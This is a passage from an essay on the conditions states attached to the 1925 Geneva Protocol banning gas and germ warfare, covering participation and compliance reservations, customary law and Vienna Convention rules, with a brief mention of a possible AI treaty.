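# Reciprocity reservations in arms control and their possible use in an AI treaty

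## The 1925 ban on poison gas and how states attach conditions to a treaty

The *Geneva Protocol* is a one-page treaty in which states promise one another not to use poison gas or germ weapons in war. Delegates signed it in Geneva on 17 June 1925, and it remains in force. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a history written for the centenary, counted 146 parties (states bound by the treaty) in April 2025. The Dutch government's treaty database lists two more since then, Honduras and Andorra.

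Many states attached conditions when they joined. France, the first to ratify, declared in 1926 that the ban bound it only toward other parties, and would stop binding it toward any enemy that broke the ban or whose allies broke it. About thirty states, including Britain, the Soviet Union and China, have made declarations with both conditions.

### What the ban covers

The parties to the Protocol accept a prohibition on "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and on similar liquids and materials, and extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". The prohibition covers only use in war, so a party may develop, manufacture, stockpile and export gas weapons without breaking the Protocol. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains in *Geneva Protocol* that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed most of that gap.

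Lawyers and diplomats distinguish a use ban, which forbids employing a weapon, from a possession or development ban, which forbids holding or making it. A state can observe a use ban towards one enemy and drop it towards another in the same war, but it cannot do that with a ban on stockpiles, because a state that destroys its stockpile no longer has the weapon to use against any enemy. The French conditions therefore make sense only for a use ban.

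The Protocol also has no inspectors and no procedure for settling an accusation. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* attributes this to the treaty being a rule of warfare, not an arms control agreement. A government that suspected gas attacks had to judge the evidence for itself. The UN Secretary-General had no mechanism for investigating such allegations until 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, and Zanders traces the legal basis of that mechanism to the Protocol.

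States have also disagreed over which substances the Protocol covers. In 1966 Hungary charged in the United Nations that it forbade the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The United States replied that the Protocol did not apply to non-toxic gases or to herbicides. Britain had maintained in 1930 that the ban covered tear gas. In 1970 it kept that position but exempted CS, the agent the Americans were using, saying that CS was not harmful to humans.

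### Versailles, Washington and the Geneva conference

States had tried to ban gas before the First World War. A declaration adopted at The Hague in 1899 outlawed asphyxiating gases, and a second Hague conference in 1907 prohibited poison and poisoned weapons. Both sides still used gas widely in the war, starting at Ypres in Belgium in 1915. According to NTI, gas caused more than a million casualties, including over 100,000 deaths.

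The victors then wrote a ban into the Treaty of Versailles (1919) that bound only Germany. Article 171, reproduced in *Geneva Protocol on Asphyxiating or Poisonous Gases*, a page on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, treated the use of gas as already illegal and forbade its "manufacture and importation" in Germany. Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary had to accept similar terms. The strictest gas rule of the period, a ban on production, was therefore imposed on defeated states, while the victors kept their own chemical plants.

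The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan made the next attempt, as equals, at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A sub-committee on gas concluded that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases, and that limits on manufacture would fail because peacetime industry used several of the same chemicals. It thought the only workable rule was not to use gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American delegation rejected this and proposed a complete ban on using gas. The other four powers agreed, and the ban became Article V of a treaty on submarines and noxious gases.

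That treaty never took effect. It needed ratification by all five signatories, and France refused because it disliked the submarine rules. This left all five without a gas rule, including the United States, whose Senate had approved the treaty without a dissenting vote.

Diplomats took up poison gas again in May 1925, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. States without a chemical industry quickly saw that the producers would keep their gas and nobody else could buy any. General de Marinis of Italy argued that a general commitment not to use gas at all would be worth far more than a ban on trade.

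The delegates' second worry, which bears more directly on conditional promises, was that Soviet Russia was not at the conference. It had no part in the Washington treaty or the Versailles restrictions, and its Nordic and East European neighbours had been nervous about it since the League began. Brazil's delegate, Admiral de Souza e Silva, pointed out that if one powerful nation stayed outside, even gas-producing states that kept the rules would be at a dangerous disadvantage. Some delegations wanted to leave the matter for a special conference that Russia might be persuaded to attend.

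Switzerland and the United States successfully pressed the conference to act immediately. The drafters took the wording of Article V of the Washington treaty, dropped the export ban, and put it in a separate protocol that any state could join. General Sosnkowski of Poland had the reference to germ warfare restored after it fell out of the draft. The conference had met to regulate the arms trade, but the protocol regulated the use of gas and left trade in it free. The arms-trade convention signed on the same day never took effect, and a US State Department list of League-era treaties still marks it "not in force".

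The Protocol's drafters avoided the waiting problem that had kept the Washington treaty from taking effect by choosing a different way to bring the Protocol into force.

### How a state becomes bound

Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified them. The Protocol has no such threshold. It takes effect for each signatory on the day that state deposits its ratification, and from then on the state is "bound as regards other Powers which have already deposited their ratifications".

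A state first signs the treaty, but signing does not by itself make it a party. Under present-day treaty law, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but the treaty's own rules do not yet apply to it. It gives its final consent at the international level by ratifying. A state that did not sign can become a party by accession. States send their ratification or accession papers to a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps them and tells the other states who has joined. France is the depositary for the Protocol.

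The United States became a party to the Protocol almost fifty years after signing it. It had proposed the gas rule at Geneva, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported in favour of the Protocol. But the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and the full Senate did not vote on it. President Nixon sent it back to the Senate in 1970, where a dispute over tear gas and herbicides blocked it for four more years. The Senate consented in December 1974, President Ford ratified in January 1975, and the United States became a party on 10 April, when the French government received the instrument of ratification. Japan also signed in 1925 and did not ratify until 1970.

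Reference works usually give 8 February 1928 as the date the Protocol entered into force. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Venezuela became the second signatory to ratify on that day. The database, however, gives the treaty's entry into force as 10 May 1926, when France became the first to ratify. The dates differ because the Protocol binds parties only toward one another, so France owed its obligations to no one until a second state ratified.

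### Reservations and the French model

A state that wants to join a treaty but dislikes some of its effects can attach a reservation. The modern rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was concluded in 1969 and took effect on 27 January 1980 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). Article 2 defines a reservation as a statement that a state makes on its own when signing, ratifying or acceding, to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions as they apply to itself. A "declaration" or "understanding" also counts as a reservation if it changes the state's obligations, but not if it merely repeats the treaty.

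Article 19, which AALCO, a legal advisory body of Asian and African governments, reprints, starts from freedom. A state may attach a reservation unless one of three obstacles stands in the way:

- the treaty prohibits the reservation;
- the treaty allows only specified reservations, and this is not among them;
- in all other cases, the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

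The Convention does not apply to treaties made before it, so it did not govern what France did in 1926, but it is still a useful standard for judging it. Because the Protocol has no clause on reservations, the only test is whether a reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, which is a matter of judgement. The Protocol can be read as an attempt to end gas warfare altogether, which a right to answer gas with gas would undermine, or as a bargain among states not to start gas warfare, which is compatible with that right.

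According to NTI's summary, France's reservation set two conditions. Under the first, a participation condition, the Protocol bound France only in its relations with other parties. Under the second, a compliance condition, France was released from the Protocol towards any enemy state whose armed forces or allies did not observe its rules.

Other governments used very similar language. Zanders quotes a typical form, which binds a state only towards countries that have themselves joined the Protocol, and releases it towards any state "whose armed forces or whose allies' armed forces fail to comply". Israel used stronger terms when it acceded in 1969. In the text published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1971), the Protocol ceases to bind *ipso facto*, meaning automatically, with no notice or ruling by anyone.

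Not every state wanted both conditions, and some wanted neither. The Netherlands and the United States kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but gave up germ weapons towards other parties whatever an enemy did. Czechoslovakia and Mongolia took the compliance condition without the participation condition. For the larger powers, the Dutch database's dates and the conditions on NTI's list give this picture:

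| State | Became a party | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10 May 1926 | Participation and compliance |
| Italy | 3 April 1928 | None |
| Soviet Union | 5 April 1928 | Participation and compliance |
| Germany | 25 April 1929 | None |
| China | August 1929 | Participation and compliance (People's Republic) |
| Britain | 9 April 1930 | Participation and compliance |
| Japan | 21 May 1970 | None |
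| United States | 10 April 1975 | Compliance, for chemical weapons only |

How much these declarations changed is debatable. In the Protocol's text, the parties already agree to be bound "as between themselves", so the participation condition looks like a restatement. Zanders goes further and treats the whole Protocol as a contract that stops applying once a party breaks it. On his account, governments attached their declarations to emphasise what was already there. According to NTI's history, however, the reservations are the reason the Protocol is, in general, a no-first-use rule, meaning a promise not to be the first to use a weapon that leaves retaliation open. Both accounts hold that the Protocol allows retaliation, but they differ on whether a state that joined without any reservation, as Germany did, gave up more than France.

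Many states have since withdrawn their reservations. NTI's page on the Protocol, last updated in April 2026, lists 23 that have not, including China, India, Israel, both Koreas and the United States. The UN General Assembly called on the remaining states to withdraw theirs in *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which it adopted by 181 votes to none, with two abstentions.

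### Does a conditional promise bring in more states, or empty the promise?

Conditions let a state join a treaty before its rivals do. In May 1926 neither Germany nor the Soviet Union was a party to the gas ban, and Germany lacked a gas industry only as long as the Versailles terms held. Because France attached conditions, it could ratify without waiting for either country and without giving up the right to respond to a gas attack in kind. If every government had insisted that its rivals ratify first, none would have ratified, and a single missing ratification had just kept the Washington treaty from taking effect.

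The argument against the French reservation is that a ban on gas matters most when an enemy is outside the treaty or willing to break it, and the French promise stops applying in those two situations. A state that reserves the right to retaliate also has a reason to stockpile gas and train with it, and its neighbours have to plan for the possibility that it will claim to be released from its promise.

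Six states on or near the Soviet border ratified between 1929 and 1933, after the Soviet Union had acceded. Estonia and Romania attached both conditions. Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland attached none, although they had as much to fear from the Soviet Union. This suggests that some exposed states did not need a written escape in order to join, at least once their rival had joined. The evidence is weak, though, because if Zanders is right about the contract, the Protocol gave those four states the same escape without any conditions attached.

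Governments considering a treaty on advanced AI face a similar choice, since the United States or China may not join or comply. They could promise restraint unconditionally or make the promise depend on what those two countries do.

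## Bound only towards states that have joined

Under a participation condition, such as the one France attached to the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas, a state owes a treaty's duties only to other parties. The condition applies separately to each pair of states, so whether the Protocol forbids one belligerent to use gas on another depends on whether both have ratified or acceded, regardless of whether other countries in the war have joined.

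Under some treaties of the previous generation, the arrival of a third country could end the obligation for everybody.

### The Hague clause that released everyone

In the 1899 Hague declaration, the parties promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The promise held only in wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a state that had not joined the declaration entered the war on either side, according to the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). This is called a general participation clause. The 1907 Hague convention on land warfare also had one in Article 2, which applied the rules only if all the belligerents were parties. Other treaties from the 1907 conference had no such clause. For example, the convention on the opening of hostilities, reprinted by the reference publisher Salem Press, took effect in any war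 between two or more parties.

Suppose that A and B, both parties to the treaty, are at war with each other, and that C, which never joined, enters the war on B's side.

| Use of gas by | Under the 1899 clause | Under a participation condition |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Allowed | Forbidden |
| B against A | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A against C | Allowed | Allowed |
| C against A | Allowed | Allowed |

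If C were also fighting B, B and C would owe each other nothing under either rule. The two rules differ only over what A and B owe each other, but that can be the most important relationship in the war. Germany joined the Protocol in 1929 and Britain in 1930, and they had been at war for over two years when the United States and Japan, neither of them a party to the Protocol, entered on opposite sides in December 1941. Under a clause like the one of 1899, either country's entry would have released Britain and Germany from their promises to each other. Under the Protocol those promises continued, while Germany and the United States owed each other nothing.

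The First World War did not really test the Hague clause. The American arms control lawyer George Bunn (1969), in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, counted 27 parties to the 1899 declaration, including every state at the conference except the United States. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, had refused because gas shells were not yet in practical use and because he thought gas as humane as other weapons. Because the United States was not a party, the declaration lapsed for all the belligerents in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States entered the war. By then they had long been arguing that their gas weapons fell outside the declaration. At Ypres the Germans released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. The French denied that their tear gas was "asphyxiating or deleterious", and the Germans pointed out that one of their gas shells also scattered shrapnel.

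Under a general participation clause, an army does not have to distinguish protected enemies from unprotected ones. But if even one small state outside the treaty enters the war, the ban stops applying among the great powers too, so a party that no longer wants to be bound has a reason to bring an outsider into the war.

The participation condition removes both problems, but it assumes that A can gas C's soldiers without touching B's, who may hold the next stretch of the front. Zanders recounts that in October 1920, in a discussion of civilian casualties, the president of the League of Nations' military advisory commission conceded that nobody could confine gas to a well-defined area. General Sosnkowski of Poland made the same point about germs in 1925. It is stronger for germs, because an epidemic spreads without further action by the army that started it. In a war against a mixed coalition,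 A's duty towards B may therefore protect C's troops too, at least where they fight beside B's.

### Soviet Russia's empty chair in 1925

The delegates at Geneva worried about the absent Soviet Union, which had declined its invitation and expressed reservations about restricting the arms trade. General de Marinis of Italy predicted in the military committee that Russia "would certainly make reserves concerning the use of toxic gases". Poland wanted to send the question to a planned conference on arms manufacture, but de Marinis thought Russia very unlikely to attend, so he backed a British and Italian proposal for a special conference that it might join.

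The committee adopted Brazil's warning that a powerful outsider would endanger the states that kept the rules. According to Zanders, the smaller countries had already reasoned that they would have to find ways to make gas themselves if a major power refused to disarm. The committee concluded that all powers had to commit to the ban, and that the delegates present had no instructions to make such a commitment.

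Poland had more reason than most to raise the Russian danger because it shared a long border with the Soviet state. A Polish medical journal warned in September 1924 that in a war the Bolsheviks would try out germ bombs mainly on Poland. The story came from the British press, and Zanders finds it unclear whether British intelligence leaked it or Russian sources planted it. Yet in his account of the debates, the Polish delegates did not use Russia's absence as an argument. Their legal adviser, Titus Komarnicki, asked governments to send delegates to the later conference with full powers to accept an absolute ban, and Poland then joined the British and Italian proposal once it covered germ warfare.

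The conference changed course on 5 June, when Colonel Lohner of Switzerland objected that the committee's text only expressed an intention to ban gas at some later date. Burton replied for the United States that the more than forty states present could adopt a text at once, which others could sign later. He added that President Coolidge would call his own conference if this one could not act. De Marinis repeated that one major state was missing, but almost every delegation that spoke sided with the Swiss and the Americans. France renewed its demand for an assurance that any aggressor would face the combined strength of the civilised nations. It did not get one, and eleven months later it ratified with its two conditions attached. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the conditions were a substitute for that assurance.

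The conference went ahead without settling the objection about Russia. The text it adopted dealt with part of the objection, because a party owed nothing to Russia if Russia stayed out. De Marinis turned out to be right about the Soviet reservations, since the Soviet Union attached both conditions when it acceded in 1928.

The dates on which states joined are evidence of how far the participation condition reassured them. According to the State Department records that Bunn reproduces, only France, Liberia, Venezuela and Italy joined before the Soviet Union, Italy by two days. Another 23 states joined between the Soviet accession and the end of 1930. Many governments seem to have waited for the Soviet Union even though the text did not require them to. The inference is not strong, because ratification is often slow and the 23 states did not all decide separately. Britain, India and four British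 Dominions joined within four months of one another.

### What the reservation added to the text

The Protocol limits the obligation to its parties in both the words "as between themselves" and the clause on ratification. The phrase comes from the Washington treaty of 1922, in which five powers agreed to be bound "between themselves" and invited others to join. The American delegate Hugh Gibson put it in a new draft at the meeting where de Marinis raised the Russian problem.

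The drafters could have written the promise without that limit, as five Central American republics had done in a 1923 convention that took effect the following year. The republics declared gas contrary to international law and promised "not to use said substances in time of war", whoever the enemy was.

So did a state that attached the participation condition gain anything by it? The pattern of reservations suggests that governments did not value it much by itself. The US government's list of parties, which runs to 1991, marks the conditions each state made, and a count from it gives these figures:

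| Conditions attached | States | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| Participation and compliance | 31 | France, Soviet Union, Britain, People's Republic of China, India |
| Compliance only | 3 | Czechoslovakia, Libya, Mongolia |
| Compliance only, for chemical weapons | 3 | Netherlands, Suriname, United States |
| Participation only | 0 | |

These are minimum figures, since the list leaves out several parties, including Israel, which attached conditions of its own. But fewer than 31 governments thought the matter through. Seven of the 31, including Burma and the Seychelles, inherited the Protocol from Britain at independence. Six others (Britain, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and South Africa) joined in the first months of 1930.

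China was the last of the great powers to attach the participation condition. The Nationalist government acceded in 1929, and the list records no condition for it. The People's Republic recognised that accession in 1952 and attached both conditions. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except the United States has therefore attached the participation condition at some point.

Six states on the list wanted a release after a breach but did not ask for the participation condition, and no state asked for the participation condition alone. We would expect this if governments thought the text already included that condition. NTI also reads the text this way, describing the American and Dutch reservations as promises never to use germ weapons against *a party*, although neither government wrote that limit into its reservation.

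The best argument that the condition had some legal effect relies on the preamble. The parties state there that they want the ban "universally accepted as a part of International Law", and in the next sentence they "accept this prohibition" before agreeing to be bound between themselves. A lawyer for a state outside the treaty could argue that accepting the ban is a commitment owed to all states, separate from the mutual promise. The French reservation rules out that argument against a state that has made it. The gain for that state is small and limited to the treaty, since a reservation does not change duties that come from elsewhere in international law.

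### Outsiders who stayed out, and outsiders who could not join

The United States and Japan, two of the strongest industrial states, remained outside the Protocol for more than four decades. Bunn found in 1969 that six of the states that had signed in 1925 had still not ratified: Brazil, El Salvador, Japan, Nicaragua, the United States and Uruguay. The US Army's manual on the law of war stated that the Protocol was "not binding on this country". By 1969 every other NATO member and the whole Warsaw Pact were parties. If Soviet forces had attacked West Germany that year, the Protocol would have barred them from using gas first against West German and British troops, but not against the American troops stationed beside them.

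Governments sometimes tried to fill such gaps with direct pledges. Britain proposed to Japan that both countries observe the Protocol in the Second World War, and Japan replied evasively. The US State Department wanted to tell Japan that the United States would comply if others did. Secretary of War Henry Stimson stopped it in February 1942 with the advice to "keep our mouths shut", apparently because the army was not yet ready to retaliate. In June President Roosevelt threatened Japan with retaliation instead.

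In theory, the participation condition gives outsiders a reason to join, because the treaty protects only its parties. The long absence of the United States and Japan suggests that this incentive is weak for a state that can make its own gas and threaten to use it, though it is much stronger for a state without that ability.

A weak state can fix this problem on its own, because any state may accede. Ethiopia joined on 18 September 1935, about two weeks before Italy, a party since 1928, invaded it, though Italy still used gas there. However, an accession takes effect only when France notifies the other parties, so a state can remain uncovered after submitting its papers. Bhutan deposited its papers in June 1978 and became a party in February 1979. Paraguay sent France a note of accession in 1933, but Bunn reports no record that France ever passed it on. The US list dates Paraguay's membership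 from 1969, so by that list Paraguay could have wrongly believed itself covered for 36 years.

Peoples without a recognised state cannot join the Protocol. On Zanders's reading, it does not bind a state fighting a colony or an insurgent group, because neither can be a party to it. Britain and France extended their ratifications to their colonies, but this did not make the colonised peoples parties, so no state was bound to observe the ban towards them.

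Refusing to recognise a state can have a similar effect even when that state has joined. Jordan, Kuwait, Libya and Syria declared that joining did not mean they recognised Israel or entered into treaty relations with it. Israel has been a party since 1969. Taken literally, these declarations mean that Israel and each of the four states owe each other nothing under the Protocol.

### Does the fear of outsiders justify the condition?

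The condition lets a government join before its rivals do. Unlike the Hague clause, it also keeps the ban in force among the parties whatever an outsider does.

The weakness of the participation condition is that it lets a party use gas first against a state that has not joined. The delegates of 1925 feared that a strong outsider would attack with gas while the treaty barred its members from responding with gas. A promise not to use gas first against any state, with a right to reply in kind, would have removed most of that fear. The condition goes further and exposes outsiders that have no gas and cannot retaliate, whereas an outsider like the Soviet Union in 1925 had other means of defending itself.

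Defenders of the condition can reply that a right to retaliate is not enough when the first strike may decide the war. A League committee warned in 1924 that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could develop and manufacture gas in secret and then attack an unprepared population. A government that has given up the option of striking first is worse off if an outsider keeps it. This is a serious argument for keeping that option against a strong and hostile neighbour. It does not justify keeping it against a colony in revolt or a small state without a chemical plant, yet the condition treats all three alike.

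### The reply from customary law

A treaty rule can bind a state that never joined the treaty if the rule has become customary law. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes customary rules as norms that grow out of what states do and that states come to regard as binding. Non-use of a weapon therefore creates a customary rule only if governments abstain because they believe the law requires it.

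In 1925 the gas ban did not clearly meet that standard. The conference's legal committee could not agree that international law already forbade gas, and de Marinis said it contained no such rule. Switzerland thought the conference could recognise one at that meeting. A state that had not joined and was attacked with gas in the following years would have had a weak claim to the ban's protection.

Bunn argued in 1969 that the rule had since become customary law and bound even the United States. A party that does not use gas may only be keeping its treaty promise, so he looked hardest at what the United States and Japan did and said, as they were almost the only industrial states that had not ratified. The United States did not use gas in the Second World War, although Bunn thought it could have gained by doing so in the Pacific in 1945. In June 1943 Roosevelt, without mentioning the Protocol,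 called such weapons "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind" and promised not to use them unless an enemy did so first.

The motive is in doubt because Bunn himself thought that officers' distaste for gas probably played a major role, and distaste is not a belief about law. Still, a president's public statement that a weapon is outlawed, made while his country is outside the treaty, is good evidence for the customary rule. NTI reports that the US government had come to regard the ban on first use as custom by 1943.

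According to NTI, the General Assembly declared in 1969, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that international law forbade armies to use any chemical or biological agent in war. Australia, Portugal and the United States voted against, and Britain and France abstained. The United States was not defending poison gas, but objected to the inclusion of tear gas and herbicides and to the Assembly's interpreting a treaty by resolution.

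According to Zanders, most governments and legal scholars now accept that the ban is customary law. If they are right, a party can no longer justify starting a gas attack on a non-party by arguing that its victim never ratified, and the participation condition has lost most of its practical effect. NTI says only that "at least the constraints on first use" are customary. If the custom covers only first use, a state that has never joined is protected from a gas attack only until it uses gas itself.

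## Released when an enemy or its ally breaks the rule

The compliance condition in France's 1926 declaration would automatically release France from its promise towards any enemy state "whose armed forces or whose allies fail to respect the prohibitions" in the Protocol. Unlike the participation condition, this one depends on how states behave during a war.

### From a ban on use to a ban on first use

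Suppose A and B are both parties, have both attached the French condition, and are at war with each other. Neither may use gas while neither side has used it. If B's army uses gas, A may use gas against B from then on, so the promise that remains is a no-first-use rule.

B does not violate the Protocol by filling depots with mustard gas, training gas troops or moving shells to the front, so A gains no right to use gas first, even when it sees an attack coming.

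In another respect, the rule is looser than an ordinary no-first-use promise, because the French wording does not require France to be the victim. If B is at war with both A and D and uses gas only on D, A may still use gas on B.

### Whose acts count

The Dutch government published the conditions that other states had attached in Tractatenblad's *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955), an issue of its official treaty series, and added later arrivals under the same title in 1981 and 1995. Many governments copied the French formula, but others changed who can trigger the release and how far it goes:

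| State | Whose use of gas or germs frees it | Towards whom | What it may then use |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1926 | The enemy's armed forces, or any ally of the enemy | That enemy | Gas and germ weapons |
| Soviet Union, 1928 | The same, counting allies "in law or in fact" | That enemy | Gas and germ weapons |
| Spain, 1929 | The other state itself | That state | Gas and germ weapons |
| Netherlands, 1930 | The enemy's armed forces, or any ally of the enemy | That enemy | Gas only |
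| China, 1952 | Any other party | Unclear | Gas and germ weapons |
| Mongolia, 1968 | A state that attacks Mongolia or Mongolia's allies | That state | Gas and germ weapons |
| Israel, 1969 | The enemy's armed forces, its allies' armed forces, or anyone operating from its territory | That enemy | Gas and germ weapons |
| Kuwait, 1971 | Any party | That party | Gas and germ weapons |
| United States, 1975 | The enemy state, or any ally of the enemy | That enemy | Gas only |

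NTI's list of reservations gives Spain, Mongolia and Kuwait the same code as France, but none of the three claimed to be released by the actions of an enemy's ally. Spain accepted the Protocol towards any state "accepting and observing" the same obligation, so only that state's own conduct matters. Mongolia's reservation covered attacks on its allies but not attacks by its enemy's allies.

Israel's reservation, by contrast, has the broadest release. In the text published in the United Nations Treaty Series, the release covers violations by "regular or irregular forces or groups or individuals" operating from an enemy state's territory. Read literally, this wording would free Israel to use gas against an enemy state if a militant group based there launched a gas attack, even if the government had tried to stop it. Jordan's reservation, made when it joined in 1977, also mentions irregular forces,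 but only those of the offending state.

The Netherlands and the United States kept a right to retaliate only with gas. The Dutch parliament wrote this limit into the law of July 1930 that approved the Protocol. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons but only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals, as Baxter and Buergenthal recount in *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*. Under either country's reservation, a violation of the chemical or the biological ban releases it from the chemical ban alone. An enemy's germ attack would therefore have freed the United States to reply with gas, but not with germs. Canada in 1991 and Britain in 1992 moved to a similar position by withdrawing their reservations for biological weapons.

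China's version is the hardest to interpret. Zhou Enlai, then foreign minister, told France in 1952 that China would apply the Protocol strictly "provided that all the other contracting and acceding Powers observe them reciprocally". Read literally, this would free China towards every other party if any one party violated the Protocol. China probably meant that it would be free only towards the violator, which is the interpretation used in NTI's list.

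### Who decides, and for how long

A state that claims to be released judges for itself whether its enemy broke the ban. Democratic Kampuchea, a Cambodian coalition government, made this explicit when it acceded to the Protocol in 1983, reserving "the right to consider" that the Protocol had ceased to bind it (United Nations Treaty Series, 1987). France, the Soviet Union and others treated that accession as void for reasons unrelated to this reservation, but every state with a compliance condition would also have had to judge violations for itself.

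An accusation can therefore have the same effect as a violation. During the Korean War, North Korea accused American forces of germ warfare, and the United States denied it. Bunn notes that the North Korean and Chinese authorities refused to admit a UN commission that was to investigate. The United States was not a party then, so no release depended on whether the charge was true. In a war between parties, a government could have cited such a charge to start using banned weapons, whether it believed the charge or had invented it.

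Like Israel, France made its release automatic (*ipso facto*, or "de plein droit" in the French text). Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States left the phrase out, but their promises also "cease" after a violation, and none of them committed to warning the enemy first. The phrase may prevent an argument about procedure, but it probably changes little else.

The conditions also differ on whether the duty returns after a violation. Spain is bound only toward states that observe the ban, so its obligation should return once the enemy complies again. France's obligation "ceases", and the declaration has no provision for reviving it. Italy gassed Ethiopian forces in 1935–36 and declared war on France in June 1940. Taken literally, the French condition left France free to use gas on Italy from the first day of that war, and on Germany too, as Italy's ally. A narrower reading would count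 only violations in the current war. That reading fits the idea of a no-first-use rule better, but the French wording doesn't require it.

### When the ally never joined

The ally clause causes the most difficulty in a war between coalitions. For example, A and B may both be parties that attached the French condition, while B's ally C never joined and uses gas on A's troops. A may use gas on C in return, because it owed C nothing under the Protocol. Whether A may also use gas on B depends on whether a state outside the treaty can "fail to respect" its prohibitions.

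Arguably C cannot, because it never promised to follow the rule. Kuwait's version avoids the problem by counting only violations by "any of the Parties".

The French wording has no such limit. It refers to the enemy's allies in general, and any army can respect or ignore a prohibition, whatever its government has signed. Bunn concludes that the clause covers an ally "whether or not the ally was a party". In his example, if Japan, a non-party, had used gas on China before the fall of France, France would have been free to use gas on Germany. Germany and Japan concluded their military alliance only in September 1940, three months after France's defeat, so the example does not quite fit the dates. His reading is still the more convincing one, because France could easily have written "parties" if it had meant only them.

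If "respect" refers to what an army does and not to what its government owes, then A also fails to respect the prohibition when it uses gas on B, even though A is entitled to do so. B is then free to use gas in reply. That is reasonable if B never used gas before. But if B started the gas war, A's reply would release B from the prohibition, and a lawyer for A would object that no state may profit from its own violation.

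Without the ally clause, and if neither A nor B had attached a compliance condition, A could answer C but would still have to keep its promise to B.

Bunn doubted that armies would keep to such distinctions. He was writing in 1969, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact each treated an attack on one member as an attack on all. If East Germany used gas on West Germany, he expected West Germany's allies to press the United States to retaliate against the Soviet Union, unless Moscow acted at once to prevent another attack. He thought allies on both sides would act as if they had all attached the French condition, even those, like Italy, that had not.

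The French legal scholar Henri Meyrowitz, whom Bunn quotes, saw a benefit in the ally clause. A state that is hard to hit may be tempted to use gas, while its more exposed allies would suffer the retaliation. The clause gives those allies a strong reason to restrain it. This works only if they can restrain it, and the French condition makes no exception for an ally that protested against the attack or learned of it afterwards.

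### The other side may rely on the reservation too

A reservation also changes what other states owe the state that made it. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation that another party has accepted changes the treaty to the same extent for both states in their dealings with each other. Lawyers often call this the mirror effect. The reservation does not change the treaty among the other parties.

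Germany attached no conditions when it joined in 1929, but it could rely on Britain's compliance condition against Britain. If one of Britain's allies had used gas, Germany would have been free to use it on British forces. Against Poland, which had also joined without conditions, Germany had only whatever rights the general law of treaties gave it. Germany therefore gave up much less than its unconditional ratification suggests.

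The mirror effect works only for a reservation that the other party has accepted. Italy could not have known of the Soviet Union's conditions when it ratified on 3 April 1928, because the Soviet Union acceded with them two days later. Under the traditional rule, an objection by Italy would have left the two countries with no treaty relations. Bunn found no party that objected to any of the compliance conditions and concluded that silence amounted to acceptance.

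Applied strictly, Article 21 has an odd result for states that gave up more than their rivals did. The Netherlands promised never to answer a biological attack with biological weapons, while the French and Soviet reservations allowed such a response. In principle, the Dutch could have relied on the French reservation against France and so recovered a right they had deliberately given up. NTI reads the Dutch promise as holding in any situation. The Dutch parliament surely intended that, but Article 21 makes it less certain legally.

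Israel used a similar idea as policy. In January 1972 it objected to the statements by Kuwait and Libya that joining the Protocol created no relations with Israel. The United Nations Treaty Series records that Israel also said the principles of its own reservation would guide its conduct towards both countries. In effect, Israel offered them the same conditional restraint that it offered everyone else, whether or not they acknowledged it.

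### What a breach allows without any reservation

If Zanders is right to treat the Protocol as a contract, the compliance condition adds nothing. The modern test, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, can serve only as a guide for a treaty this old. Under Article 60, a state commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Using gas in breach of the Protocol clearly qualifies.

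When a treaty has many parties, Article 60 gives them different rights after a breach:

- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend the treaty for itself, towards everyone, if a single breach radically changes every party's position.
- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator alone or altogether.

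If B gasses A's troops, A is specially affected and may suspend its promise to B. This matches the core of the French condition. Bunn, working from an earlier version of the rule, concluded that in this respect the condition changed nothing.

The reservation and Article 60 give different results when the victim is not A or the violator is not B. If B uses gas only on D, A is probably not specially affected. The breach also doesn't change every party's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty would. A state that secretly rebuilds a forbidden arsenal endangers every state that has disarmed, whereas parties to a use ban that are at peace with B can keep their promises to one another. If B's ally C uses gas, B has committed no breach, so Article 60 gives A no right to suspend its promise to B. If C is not a party, it cannot commit a material breach of the treaty. Bunn therefore regarded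 the ally clause as a true reservation, one that changed what France owed.

The French condition also takes effect at once, whereas a state that wants to suspend a treaty under the Vienna Convention must normally notify the other parties and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency.

The most important limit is in the fifth paragraph of Article 60, under which states cannot suspend provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially bans on reprisals against people whom those treaties protect. Lawyers can argue either way about whether this covers the gas ban. The ban spares soldiers and civilians a form of suffering that its preamble says the civilised world has condemned, but it regulates a weapon, and its drafters framed it as an exchange of promises among states. If it counts as humanitarian protection, a state without a compliance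 condition cannot suspend it even towards an enemy that uses gas, and the French condition is much more valuable than Zanders's reading suggests.

### Release and reprisal

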